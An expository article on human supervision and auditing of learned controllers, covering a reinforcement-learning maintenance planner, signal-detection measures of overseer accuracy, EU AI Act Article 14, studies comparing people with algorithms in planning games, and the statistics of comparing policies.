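# Can People Supervise and Audit Learned Planning and Control Systems?

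## Learned controllers and what overseeing them involves

A learned controller is a computer program trained to choose one action after another in a changing situation. Older controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller may decide when to repair a bridge, where to send fire crews or how to steer a car. Some plan several moves ahead, and others react step by step. A bad choice by either kind can waste money or kill people. The usual safeguard is a person who watches the program and can stop it, or who examines it beforehand and can keep it out of use.

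How well people can oversee learned controllers is an empirical question, and a difficult one because "oversight" covers several tasks that call on different abilities. An engineer may notice at once that a repair programme is running over budget and still be unable to predict what the software behind it will do next winter.

### A component that wears out

A small maintenance problem from *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning* (Koutas, Bismut and Straub, 2023) illustrates what such a program does. A single structural component deteriorates over 20 time steps, which one can think of as years. At each step, an operator gets one reading of the component's condition and then picks one of four actions.

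| Action | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Deterioration grows at its current rate |
| Slow the wear | 1 | Lowers the rate by 0.2 per step from then on |
| Repair | 5 | Takes 10.5 units off the deterioration |
| Replace | 100 | Installs a new component with its own starting condition and rate |

Deterioration starts at about −133 on the model's scale and rises by about 6.4 per step, and both numbers vary between components. A component fails when its deterioration passes a critical level, and the owner then pays 150 per step until it is repaired or replaced.

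The problem is hard for two reasons. First, the readings contain random error, so a bad reading may mean a bad component or a bad measurement, and no instrument measures the rate of wear. Second, the benefit of slowing the wear is delayed. Doing so costs little and has almost no effect that year, but with *n* steps to go, it takes 0.2 × *n* units off the final deterioration for a cost of 1. A repair takes off 2.1 units for each unit of cost, whenever it happens, so the two are equally good value about ten steps from the end. This rough calculation ignores the risk of failing earlier, but it agrees with the near-optimal solution that Koutas and colleagues computed, which mostly slows the wear in the first half of the component's life and mostly repairs in the second.

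### Policies, rewards and hidden states

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, or for every history of observations. "Repair whenever the reading passes a fixed limit" is a policy. So is "slow the wear at every step, whatever the reading", which Koutas and colleagues used as a benchmark. Infrastructure owners mostly rely on simple rules, such as fixed inspection intervals, together with expert judgement.

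To compare policies one needs a score. Researchers call the score for a single step the reward, and in the maintenance problem it is simply the cost with a minus sign. What counts is the expected total over the whole lifetime:

expected life-cycle cost = average of Σ γᵗ × (cost of the action at step *t* + cost of failure at step *t*)

The factor γ is 1/1.02, so a cost one step later counts about 2% less. The average covers all the ways wear and measurement error might turn out, so a good policy can still do badly by chance in a single run.

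A partially observable decision problem (POMDP, from "partially observable Markov decision process") is a sequence of decisions in which the decision-maker must infer the true state from noisy observations. The standard approach is to use a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state given all observations and actions so far. In the maintenance example, the belief can be summarized by two numbers, the current best estimates of the deterioration and its rate. The uncertainty in those estimates depends only on the step, so it can be calculated in advance.

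For each belief *b* and action *a* there is a Q-value, the expected cost from now to the end if the operator takes *a* now and acts optimally afterwards. Q-values obey a relation known as the Bellman equation:

Q(*b*, *a*) = expected cost now + γ × average over the next reading of the lowest Q-value at the updated belief

No steps follow the last one, so its Q-values are easy to find. The Q-values for earlier steps can then be calculated by working backwards to the first, and the best action at any belief is the one with the lowest Q-value. Koutas and colleagues did this on a fine grid of beliefs and obtained a policy that beat every other they tried. They use it as the reference policy for judging the others.

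The method needs an explicit probability model of the system, and it becomes unworkable as the number of components grows. Reinforcement learning avoids both difficulties by training a policy through trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Koutas and colleagues trained a neural network in rounds of 500 simulated component lifetimes. In each simulation, the computer usually took the action with the network's lowest cost estimate and sometimes took a random one to explore alternatives. It then compared each of the network's cost estimates with the cost that followed plus the estimate for the next step, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Training stopped after at most 500 rounds, or 250,000 simulated lifetimes. A single run took 25 seconds on a workstation.

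### Why nobody can read the network like a manual

At each step, the trained network receives the previous action and the new reading, and it outputs four estimated Q-values. If these were 31, 30, 28 and 118 (invented figures), the program would order a repair, because the third value, the one for repair, is the lowest. An operator sees nothing beyond this unless someone builds a way to show more.

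A maintenance manual would list the conditions for repair and perhaps the reasons for them. The network contains 57,195 adjustable numbers, and none of them is a repair threshold or an estimate of the rate of wear. Anyone with the file can print all the numbers, but they come with no explanation of what they mean. Between steps the network also carries forward a block of internal numbers that serves as its memory of past readings and actions, so the same reading in the same year can lead to a repair for one component and not for another.

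The reference policy is much easier to inspect than the network. Koutas and colleagues drew it as a set of maps, one for each of several time steps, with the estimated deterioration on one axis, the estimated rate on the other and a colour for each action. They could not draw such maps directly for the network, because it takes readings as input rather than a belief. Instead, they ran it through 500 simulated histories, calculated the belief alongside and plotted the network's actions at step 10. Components with nearly the same estimated condition got different actions. Koutas and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had not fully captured the underlying belief, and as one reason why it cost more than the reference policy. Training the network again gave a noticeably different policy at a similar average cost, so a careful description of one network may not apply to the next.

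The same study also tested a more transparent method, Monte Carlo tree search, which picks each action by simulating many possible futures from the current belief. An examiner can start it from any belief and see which action it picks. But it was far slower than the network and performed worse, especially when the readings were very noisy. This was a toy problem, though, with one component and four actions.

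### Supervision and audit

Supervision means overseeing a controller while it runs, with the power to stop it or change its actions. The maintenance supervisor, seeing in year 12 that the program proposes to do nothing, can order a repair instead. An audit means examining a controller before or after use to decide whether it is fit for its task. The auditor of the maintenance network can take weeks and run it through a million simulated lifetimes, as its developers did, but cannot order a repair to a particular component in year 12.

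Researchers define "oversight" differently. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, define it as monitoring and intervening in tasks that an AI system supports, typically at run time, to reduce risks sufficiently. One legal talk at the seminar used a broader definition that also included examining outputs at a later "inspection time" and allowed for design choices made beforehand. The report treats auditors as overseers outside run time and suggests that they need different tools. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, holds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that real-time oversight can matter most, since a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This is true of any single decision, but an auditor with a simulator is more likely than a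 supervisor who sees one component age to find a defect that runs through the whole policy.

Supervision and audit both break down into smaller tasks:

- Judging results, that is, deciding from costs and failures whether the policy is any good. One failure in 20 years proves little, because a sound policy may accept some risk of failure.
- Predicting behaviour, for instance saying what the program will do if the next reading is much worse than the last.
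- Finding faults. An auditor might look for the kinds of history after which the network repairs too late.
- Checking stated rules, such as "the program never leaves a failed component alone for two steps running".
- Intervening in time, which includes noticing the problem, settling on a better action and carrying it out before the damage occurs.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. For example, a person who can perfectly predict the program's next move may still not know whether that move is good.

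The choice of overseer also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study of co-design workshops, notes that the role usually goes either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect failures of AI systems. For the maintenance network, the choice is between someone who knows about corrosion and someone who knows how neural networks fail.

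*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) proposed three conditions for an overseer to make a difference. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access") and intentions that fit the role. The Dagstuhl participants added self-control. An engineer who cannot order a repair lacks power, and one who sees only four cost estimates probably lacks knowledge. An engineer who approves everything in order to go home early has the wrong intentions, and one who knows the right action but does not take it because of fatigue or haste lacks self-control.

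Under the Dagstuhl definition, oversight is effective only if it reduces the risk sufficiently, so having a person present is not enough. The EDPS makes the same point and warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often bring in an AI system hoping it will decide better than human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. But they add that operators have caught errors in some documented cases.

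### Measuring how well an overseer detects faults

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection is an established framework that psychologists use to measure how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same framework to monitoring. The first precondition it lists is that the overseer can detect the relevant cues. A poor interface, too little time or a lack of training can prevent this.

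To count correct detections, researchers must first identify which decisions are faulty. In the maintenance example, the reference solution gives the expected cost of the chosen action and of the best available action for any belief, so a decision can be defined as faulty if the difference exceeds some tolerance. By this standard, a sound decision can still turn out badly. Most real systems have no reference policy, so researchers have to plant faults themselves or rely on expert judgement.

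The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty decisions that the overseer flags. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of sound decisions that the overseer wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a person who objects to everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory combines them into two other numbers:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the overseer tells faulty decisions from sound ones, regardless of how readily they object in general. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The criterion, c, measures that readiness to object, and is positive for someone who objects sparingly and negative for someone who objects freely. Both formulas assume that the evidence for faulty and for sound decisions follows two bell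 curves of equal width, which may not hold in a given study.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 decisions, of which 1% are faulty, with *H* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.10. The overseer's d′ is about 1.53, well above guessing. The overseer catches 6 of the 10 faulty decisions but also objects to 99 of the 990 sound ones, so 6 of the 105 objections, or about 6%, are right.

The overseer could try objecting less often, or more often. The table keeps sensitivity where it was and moves only the criterion.

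| Readiness to object | *H* | *F* | c | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.56 | about 2 | about 10 | 18% |
| As in the example | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| High | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 9 | 396 | 2% |

No row in the table looks satisfactory. To catch 6 in 10 faults and be right in half of their objections, the overseer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6% and a d′ of roughly 2.8. Whether a low share of correct objections is tolerable depends on the benefit of a correct override and the harm of a wrong one.

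The overseer's objections are often wrong mainly because faults are rare. If 10% of the decisions were faulty, the same overseer would be right in 40% of objections, and if half were faulty, in 86%. A study that plants a fault in every second trial can therefore find that overseers' objections are nearly always correct, even though the same people, with the same sensitivity, would mostly raise false alarms about a controller that seldom errs.

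Other tasks need other measures. Comparisons of skill can use the performance gap, which is the difference in average score between people and an algorithm on the same task with the same information. For interventions, Langer and colleagues suggest measures including the time to resolution and whether the overseer followed the agreed protocol. They also propose comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. This comparison is the most convincing, because an overseer may detect faults well but respond in ways that make matters worse.

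### What Article 14 asks for

European law will soon require human oversight for many of these systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

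- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine puts out;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 imposes a duty to enable supervision, while other parts of the Act cover audits. It sets no minimum share of faults that an overseer must catch. The legal working group at Dagstuhl concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement beyond legal criteria.

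The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Machinery now follows a separate route, under which the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

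A maintenance planner for a bridge or a gas network might or might not come under Article 14. The amendment narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether some systems are classed as high-risk, to systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It excludes those that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient. A provider who sells the planner purely to save money could therefore argue that Article 14 does not apply. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

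## People against algorithms in planning games

When supervisors override a program that plans better than they do, they will often replace its choice with a worse one. It therefore helps to know how well people plan on their own, although someone who plays poorly may still be good at auditing the program.

Researchers can compare people with algorithms using a serious game, which simulates a working task to study or train real decisions. In a game, two managers can each maintain the same simulated bridge for 20 years, in minutes and without risk to a real one. Researchers can't do this with a real bridge because they can't undo 20 years of aging before the second manager starts.

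### What a fair comparison needs

A performance gap between people and algorithms means little unless both play the same game, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. For example, an engineer and a trained network might each manage the deteriorating component from the maintenance problem for 20 steps.

For a fair comparison, the engineer and the network need the same information. The network keeps a memory of past readings and actions, so the engineer should at least get a written log, or the game will partly measure memory. They also need the same luck, since one of them might otherwise draw a component that wears unusually fast. The designer can fix every component's wear and every measurement error in advance and use the same draws for both players, or run enough games for luck to average out. They need the same objective, because an engineer who earns a bonus for avoiding failures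 will repair more often than a network trained to minimise total cost, and will then look worse on cost. Finally, they need the same number of decisions, because a network that may act every year has an advantage over an engineer who may act only every fifth year.

Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so researchers often rescale them:

normalised score = (human − random) / (reference − random)

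A player or algorithm that does no better than random choice gets 0, and one that matches the reference policy gets 1. In the maintenance problem, the scores are negative costs. Choosing randomly among the four actions would cost about 440 over the component's life in actions alone, because a quarter of the choices would be replacements at 100 each. The other costs in this table are invented.

| | Expected cost | Score, measured from random choice | Score, measured from a simple rule |
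|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 440 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Simple rule | 120 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Engineer | 100 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Trained network | 50 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Reference policy | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The engineer's first score, for example, is (−100 + 440) / (−40 + 440) = 0.85. The engineer spends twice as much as the network, yet their scores are only 0.13 apart and both look excellent. If the simple rule replaces random play as the zero point, they are 0.63 apart. Random play is so poor here that anyone who avoids pointless replacements beats it, so a study should also report the raw costs and the score of a sensible rule of thumb.

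### The wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire game, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants. The map is a forest of 10 × 10 tiles with a fire already burning. Each turn, the player puts water on one burning tile, which extinguishes it and leaves it burnt, while the other burning tiles may ignite their healthy neighbours. A burning tile that gets no water burns out after three turns, and burnt tiles never catch fire again. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

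How easily a tile catches fire depends on its density *p*, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and which players see as one to nine trees. Each burning neighbour makes one attempt per turn and succeeds with probability *p*. With *n* burning neighbours, this gives:

probability of catching fire = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tile of density 0.5 next to two fires thus has a 75% chance of igniting. A small fire heading for dense forest three tiles away may matter more than the tile with the most trees beside it, so always watering the latter may be a mistake. As with slowing the wear of a component, the benefit of a good move may appear only several turns later.

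The algorithm in this study was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that, like the maintenance network, estimates Q-values. Here, Q-values are expected rewards, so the highest is best. The reward in each turn was minus the number of tiles that caught fire, with an extra penalty at the end of each game to speed up training. Straitouri and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 maps, balanced across five levels of difficulty, and simulated each map 75 times, for a total of 150,000 games. They let the network apply water only to burning tiles with at least one healthy neighbour, so it never had to learn that water is useless elsewhere.

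The human players completed a short tutorial, a comprehension check and ten games in about 20 minutes. They earned £9 an hour, and the top 10% of scorers earned double.

Two percentages reported by Straitouri and colleagues suggest that the network lost roughly 28% less forest than unaided people did. People whose choices the system narrowed achieved 29.65% more reward than people alone and 2.31% more than the network alone. Because the rewards are negative, "more reward" means less forest lost. If people alone lost 40 tiles on average (an invented figure), people with the system would lose about 28.1 and the network about 28.8. It is unknown how far either people or the network were from perfect play, since Straitouri and colleagues compared their network with rules of thumb and had no optimal policy.

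### How narrowing the choice works

Most decision aids recommend an action, and the person must judge when to follow the advice. Straitouri and colleagues removed this judgement by fading out the burning tiles that the network rates poorly, so the player must pick one of the rest.

In each turn, the system rescales the network's Q-values so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0. It keeps the best tile and every other tile that satisfies

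scaled Q-value + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much freedom the player has, and *W* is a small random bonus, usually below 0.01. Suppose five tiles are burning, with scaled values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.92, 0.60 and 0. At ε = 0 the network in effect determines the choice, except when the random bonus lets through a tile nearly tied for the highest value. At ε = 0.1 the player can choose among the first three tiles. At ε = 1 the player can choose any of the five, without help from the network.

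The random bonus serves to make the effect of ε smooth. Without it, a tiny increase in ε could suddenly admit a tile that players often choose badly. Straitouri and colleagues proved that if ε changes to ε′, the probabilities of the possible sets of tiles change by a total of at most

[2√2 / (σ√π)] × |ε − ε′|

where σ sets the typical size of the bonus. They used σ = 0.01, which makes the factor about 160, so the bound has content only for changes in ε of roughly 0.01 or less. The average reward is then smooth in ε too, and this permits an efficient search for the best setting. The search tries the midpoint of each interval of ε values, drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the leader, halves the rest and repeats. In tests on the collected games, it came closer to the best setting than an evenly spaced grid did with the same number of games.

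The best setting was around ε = 0.1. Much of the gain over unaided play is easy to explain, because the system removes moves that the network rates as serious mistakes, and in this game those ratings are usually right. Players using the system also outperformed the network, so they must on average have chosen better among the remaining tiles than the network's own ranking would have, possibly because Q-values are imperfect estimates. When the values of two tiles differ by a few hundredths, their order may be close to arbitrary, and a person who notices a thin strip of forest that could serve as a firebreak may choose better. Straitouri and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they list the causes of the gain as an open question.

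The 2.31% also needs some caution. In the invented example, it amounts to less than one tile per game. Straitouri and colleagues also picked the best of many settings using the same games on which they scored it, which tends to overstate its performance. However, they report a statistically significant difference from the network (p = 0.01) for games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12.

The system is an odd model of oversight because the program restricts the person. A player who sees that the network has badly misjudged the fire cannot water a faded tile, and so lacks the power over the system that Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs. This does little harm when the network rarely makes large errors, as in a game on which it has trained 150,000 times, but it could do great harm in a fire unlike any in the simulator.

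### The cyber-defence game

People did better in a game published the following year. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), Aref, Wei and Mandayam report on 80 software and IT workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another online platform. Each defended a six-node cloud network against a DQN attacker for 40 rounds. In every round, the defender picked one node to protect and the attacker picked one to target. The attacker took the targeted node's data only if the defender was not protecting it. The score was the share of data that stayed safe.

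All players saw the payoffs and the results of past rounds, and half also saw forecasts based on the attacker's likely behaviour. Two DQNs served as automated defenders under matching conditions, one learning from rewards alone and the other also using the forecasts. Aref and colleagues ran each DQN 40 times and compared average protection in blocks of ten rounds.

People led the programs in rounds 1 to 10, fell behind in rounds 11 to 20, and led again in both later blocks. In the last ten rounds, people with forecasts did best, followed in order by people without forecasts, the defender with forecasts, and the plain DQN. The differences were small, and the spreads overlapped in every block. Aref and colleagues ran no significance test between people and programs, and they treat the ranking only as a description.

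The automated defenders also started the session untrained, and 40 rounds is very little experience for a neural network. To explore, they made on average about 66% of their moves at random in the first ten rounds, and still 8% in the last ten. The game is therefore evidence, if anything, that people can learn more from 40 rounds than a DQN can. It leaves open how people would do against a DQN trained for 150,000 rounds. The attacker followed the same schedule of random moves, so for much of the session nobody faced a competent opponent.

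The scoring scale also makes the results hard to interpret. At most one node can fall per round, so even a hopeless defender keeps most of the data safe. If both sides chose nodes entirely at random, the expected share of safe data would be 1 − (1/6 × 5/6), or about 0.861. Over all 40 rounds, people averaged 0.859 with forecasts and 0.853 without. They may still have played better than chance, because their attacker became more purposeful as the session went on, which would have lowered a random defender's score too. But we can't tell how much skill the averages reflect without a score normalised against a random defender facing that same attacker, which is missing.

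Aref and colleagues found one clear pattern in the human play. After a successful defence, players chose the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% and 8% of the time, respectively. Choosing at random would give 17%. The automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. Aref and colleagues link this to prospect theory, which holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, but they accept that a simple habit of staying after a win and moving after a loss would produce the same pattern. Against an attacker that mostly moves at random, the last round contains little information about the next.

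### Hard for people, easy for algorithms

Average scores do not show whether people and algorithms struggle with the same things. Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) built an earlier game to study this question in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*. The player clears coloured shapes from a 6 × 6 board by putting each into one of four corner buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece, and the player learns at once whether a move was allowed. For each rule, about 25 Mechanical Turk workers played three to seven boards each. Two reinforcement learning algorithms also played, starting from scratch. A DQN played up to 4,000 boards, and an older method called REINFORCE played up to 60,000.

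Four basic rules gave a random move the same 25% chance of success:

- each shape has its own bucket;
- each piece goes into the nearest bucket;
- moves alternate between the bottom-left and top-right buckets;
- moves go round the four buckets clockwise.

People found these rules about equally hard, and only the nearest-bucket and alternating rules differed significantly in difficulty. For the algorithms, every pair of rules differed significantly. Both algorithms learned the nearest-bucket rule most easily and had the most trouble with the shape rule, which many people would call the simplest of the four. Pulick and colleagues attribute this to how they described the board to the algorithms. The description represented stars in different squares as unrelated facts, so the algorithms had to learn about stars separately for each square.

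Pulick and colleagues then loosened the rules, for instance by letting every second move in the clockwise sequence go anywhere. All the looser versions were easier for the algorithms because more ways of playing worked. People found the looser sequences harder. The researchers think this is probably because people form a theory and test it, and when almost any move succeeds, they see fewer rejections that would rule out a wrong theory.

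This study doesn't provide an overall score gap, because it measured people by when they first made ten correct moves in a row and algorithms by their total errors before settling on a working policy. It is useful for oversight because it compares which situations people and algorithms find difficult, and these don't match. A supervisor who focuses on the situations that feel difficult may be watching the wrong ones if the controller fails at something a person finds trivial.

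Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a different kind of opponent because they have general training but usually no practice at the game. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and early 2025 with 360 people, 120 per task, on adapted versions of three psychological tests. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw 80 times from four decks and must learn which ones pay in the long run. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, they bet on whether a coin is under a red or a blue box, knowing how many boxes there are of each color. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they match cards by a rule that changes without warning after eight correct answers in a row.

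All five models beat the human participants on the Iowa task. On the card task, four models beat the participants and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. On the betting task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 beat the participants, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Two features of the set-up favoured the models. Each prompt included the record of previous choices and outcomes, whereas people saw the latest result and their running total and had to remember the rest. The models' training texts may also have included well-known psychological tests. Li and colleagues reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs to limit this effect, but may not have removed it entirely.

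The betting task also shows how much the comparison between people and models depends on the objective. Li and colleagues' reference strategy always bets 95% of the current score on the more common colour. With six red boxes and four blue, this gains 19% per round on average, but a player who wins once and loses once is left with under 10% of the original score. People bet cautiously when the odds were close and raised their stakes as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% throughout. The models did better by total score, but someone managing public money might still prefer the people's caution.

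### Infrastructure games for professionals

The players in these experiments were online workers and young people at universities. Engineers and asset managers have also played serious games, but mostly for other purposes.

In *A gaming approach to networked infrastructure management*, Van Riel, Post and colleagues (2016) designed Maintenance in Motion, a game in which players maintain drinking water pipes, gas pipes, sewers and streets. Each player wants to spend their own budget well, but the team also wants to keep the whole system in good condition at low public cost, which requires coordination. Van Riel (2016) thanks participating organisations including Dutch water companies, municipalities and engineering consultancies.

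The experiment varied how accurately players knew the condition of their assets. Van Riel, Langeveld and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of information quality on decision-making for networked infrastructure management*, found that single players were more cost-effective with perfect information than with imperfect information. In teams, perfect information hardly changed the collective result. Van Riel and colleagues conclude that the group's choices came mainly from negotiation and compromise. If four departments have to agree before anyone can override a planner, a display that gives them better information may not improve oversight much.

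In the Road Maintenance Planning Game of Scharpff, Schraven and colleagues (2019), players act as contractors who share a road network. Each has four projects to schedule within 52 weeks, with four possible methods for each project. On one road segment, the cheapest method costs about €2.03 million and takes nine weeks, but a 33% chance of running four weeks over brings its expected cost to about €2.32 million. A method with no risk of delay costs €3.18 million. Players submit their plans, the game combines them and calculates the effect on traffic, and planning continues in rounds until all players accept the result.

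Scharpff and colleagues built the conflict of interest into the prizes. In each session the most profitable contractor won a €2.50 scratch ticket, while every member of the team with the least traffic disruption across all sessions won a €10 voucher. To keep luck out of the team prize, they judged it on the expected disruption of the final plan, before any delays occurred. Players then threw dice to determine the delays, and the profit prize depended on the result. A comparison of people with an algorithm could likewise score the quality of a plan separately from its outcome.

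Some games in this field have aims other than measuring skill. *Serious gaming for better cooperation in flood defence asset management* (Den Heijer, 2023) describes one that 67 professionals played to improve mutual understanding among the people responsible for flood defences.

Maintenance in Motion and the road game compare people under different conditions but do not pit them against a learned maintenance policy, so they cannot show how engineers would fare against one. Such a contest would be fairly easy to stage with the component problem, which already has a reference policy and a trained network, but it would still need engineers, a good interface and a log of past readings.

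### Which designs inflate the gap

The experiments differ most in how much practice each side had.

| Study | People's practice | Algorithm's practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straitouri and colleagues | A tutorial and ten games | 150,000 games | Network far ahead of unaided people |
| Aref and colleagues | 40 rounds | 40 rounds | People slightly ahead at the end, no test |
| Pulick and colleagues | Three to seven boards | Up to 4,000 or 60,000 boards | No common score |
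| Li and colleagues | 64 or 80 rounds | The same, after general training | Models mostly ahead |

Short practice very probably inflates the gap in the wildfire game. Few people master an unfamiliar planning task in 20 minutes, and the unaided games were mixed in with games that restricted players' choices, so most players had little experience of playing entirely on their own. The cyber-defence result fits this explanation, since the network's advantage disappeared when both sides had equally little practice, but that study used a different game with a much cruder score. Straitouri and colleagues have published their data, so it may be possible to check whether players were still improving by the tenth game.

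Using novices probably inflates the gap as well, though perhaps less than one would expect. A fire officer would bring years of knowledge about wind, terrain, roads and crews, but the wildfire game contains none of these. Experts might therefore beat novices by much less on the game's grid of trees than in a real forest. Straitouri and colleagues mention disaster response as a field where people have relevant information that is hard to quantify. Their game gives players no such information, so it leaves out one of the main reasons for having a human overseer.

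The effect of low stakes is harder to predict. A player who earns a few pounds may not bother to count trees, which would widen the gap. Someone responsible for a real fire would try harder but would also be frightened and tired. The bonus scheme, which doubles the pay of the top 10%, also gives players some reason to gamble on a very high score, whereas the network was trained to do well on average.

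Straitouri and colleagues tested the network on fires that spread by the same rules it had trained on, which favours the network. Real fires do not follow a formula with one density per tile, and a policy that exploits the details of a simulator may lose much of its advantage outside it. People would also have to adapt, but they have less to unlearn. A better test would train the network on one version of the fire, then have people and the network play another version with a rule change that neither had seen.

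Other features make people look better by comparison. The automated defenders in the cyber game were still making random moves when Aref and colleagues scored them. Even random play earns about 0.86 on the scoring scale, so any gap between people and algorithms would look small. Small games also favor people. A player can take in a hundred tiles at a glance, but not the thousands of pipes under a city, where a well-trained planner might have a larger lead than it had in the wildfire game.

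## Judging a policy by its results

The wildfire scores are averages over thousands of games, but the owner of a real bridge sees one outcome. That outcome may come 20 years after the decisions that led to it, and much of it may be luck.

Suppose the program in the maintenance problem proposes to do nothing in year 12, when a repair would lower the chance of failure by 2 percentage points (an invented figure). If we ignore later years, doing nothing is the better choice, because the repair would save 0.02 × 150 = 3 on average but cost 5. Yet one in every 50 components left unrepaired will fail when a repair would have saved it, and its owner will probably conclude that the program made a mistake.

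Watching one component for its whole life gives only limited evidence about whether a policy is sound. Suppose 5% of components fail at some point under a sound policy and 10% under a poor one. An auditor who initially thinks the two policies equally likely should raise the probability of the poor one from 50% to 67% after seeing one component fail, but lower it only to 49% if the component survives. Even after 20 components in a row survive, the auditor should be only 75% sure that the policy is sound.

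### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an auditor runs each of two policies *n* times, in separate simulations, and compares their average costs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the cost of a single run, which measures how widely costs spread around their mean, and let *d* be the true difference between the two expected costs. An average of *n* runs has variance *s*²/*n*. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

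SE = *s*√(2/*n*)

Two equally good policies will also show some difference by chance. To be fooled in only 5% of such cases, the auditor declares a difference only when the observed gap exceeds z₁ × SE, with z₁ = 1.96. If the true difference is *d*, the observed gap scatters around *d*. For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time (the "power" of the test), *d* must lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

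*d* = (z₁ + z₂) × *s*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs per policy:

*n* = 2(z₁ + z₂)² *s*² / *d*²

If the policies differ by 10% and the spread is 50% of the mean, *s*/*d* is 5 and *n* is 2 × 2.8² × 25, or about 392 runs per policy and 784 in all. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

A computer can easily simulate 784 component lifetimes. An authority with 100 similar bridges, 50 under each policy, would have to wait 20 years and could then reliably detect only a difference of 28% or more.

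Researchers who test learned controllers on physical robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that these tests often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and that many researchers don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points on a success rate near 50%, and 100 trials leave ±10.

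### Running both policies on the same events

Much of the spread in cost comes from events that no policy controls. A component that happens to wear quickly will tend to cost more whoever maintains it. Giving both policies the same luck, as in a fair game between people and an algorithm, removes much of this spread. The auditor then looks at the difference in cost within each pair of runs. If ρ is the correlation between the two costs across pairs, the number of pairs needed is

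*n* = 2(1 − ρ)(z₁ + z₂)² *s*² / *d*²

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the 392 runs per policy to about 40 pairs, or 80 runs instead of 784.

| True difference in cost | Separate runs, per policy | Pairs, if ρ = 0.9 | Pairs, if ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,568 | 157 | 502 |
| 10% | 392 | 40 | 126 |
| 20% | 98 | 10 | 32 |

The smallest numbers are somewhat optimistic, because ten pairs give only a rough idea of the spread.

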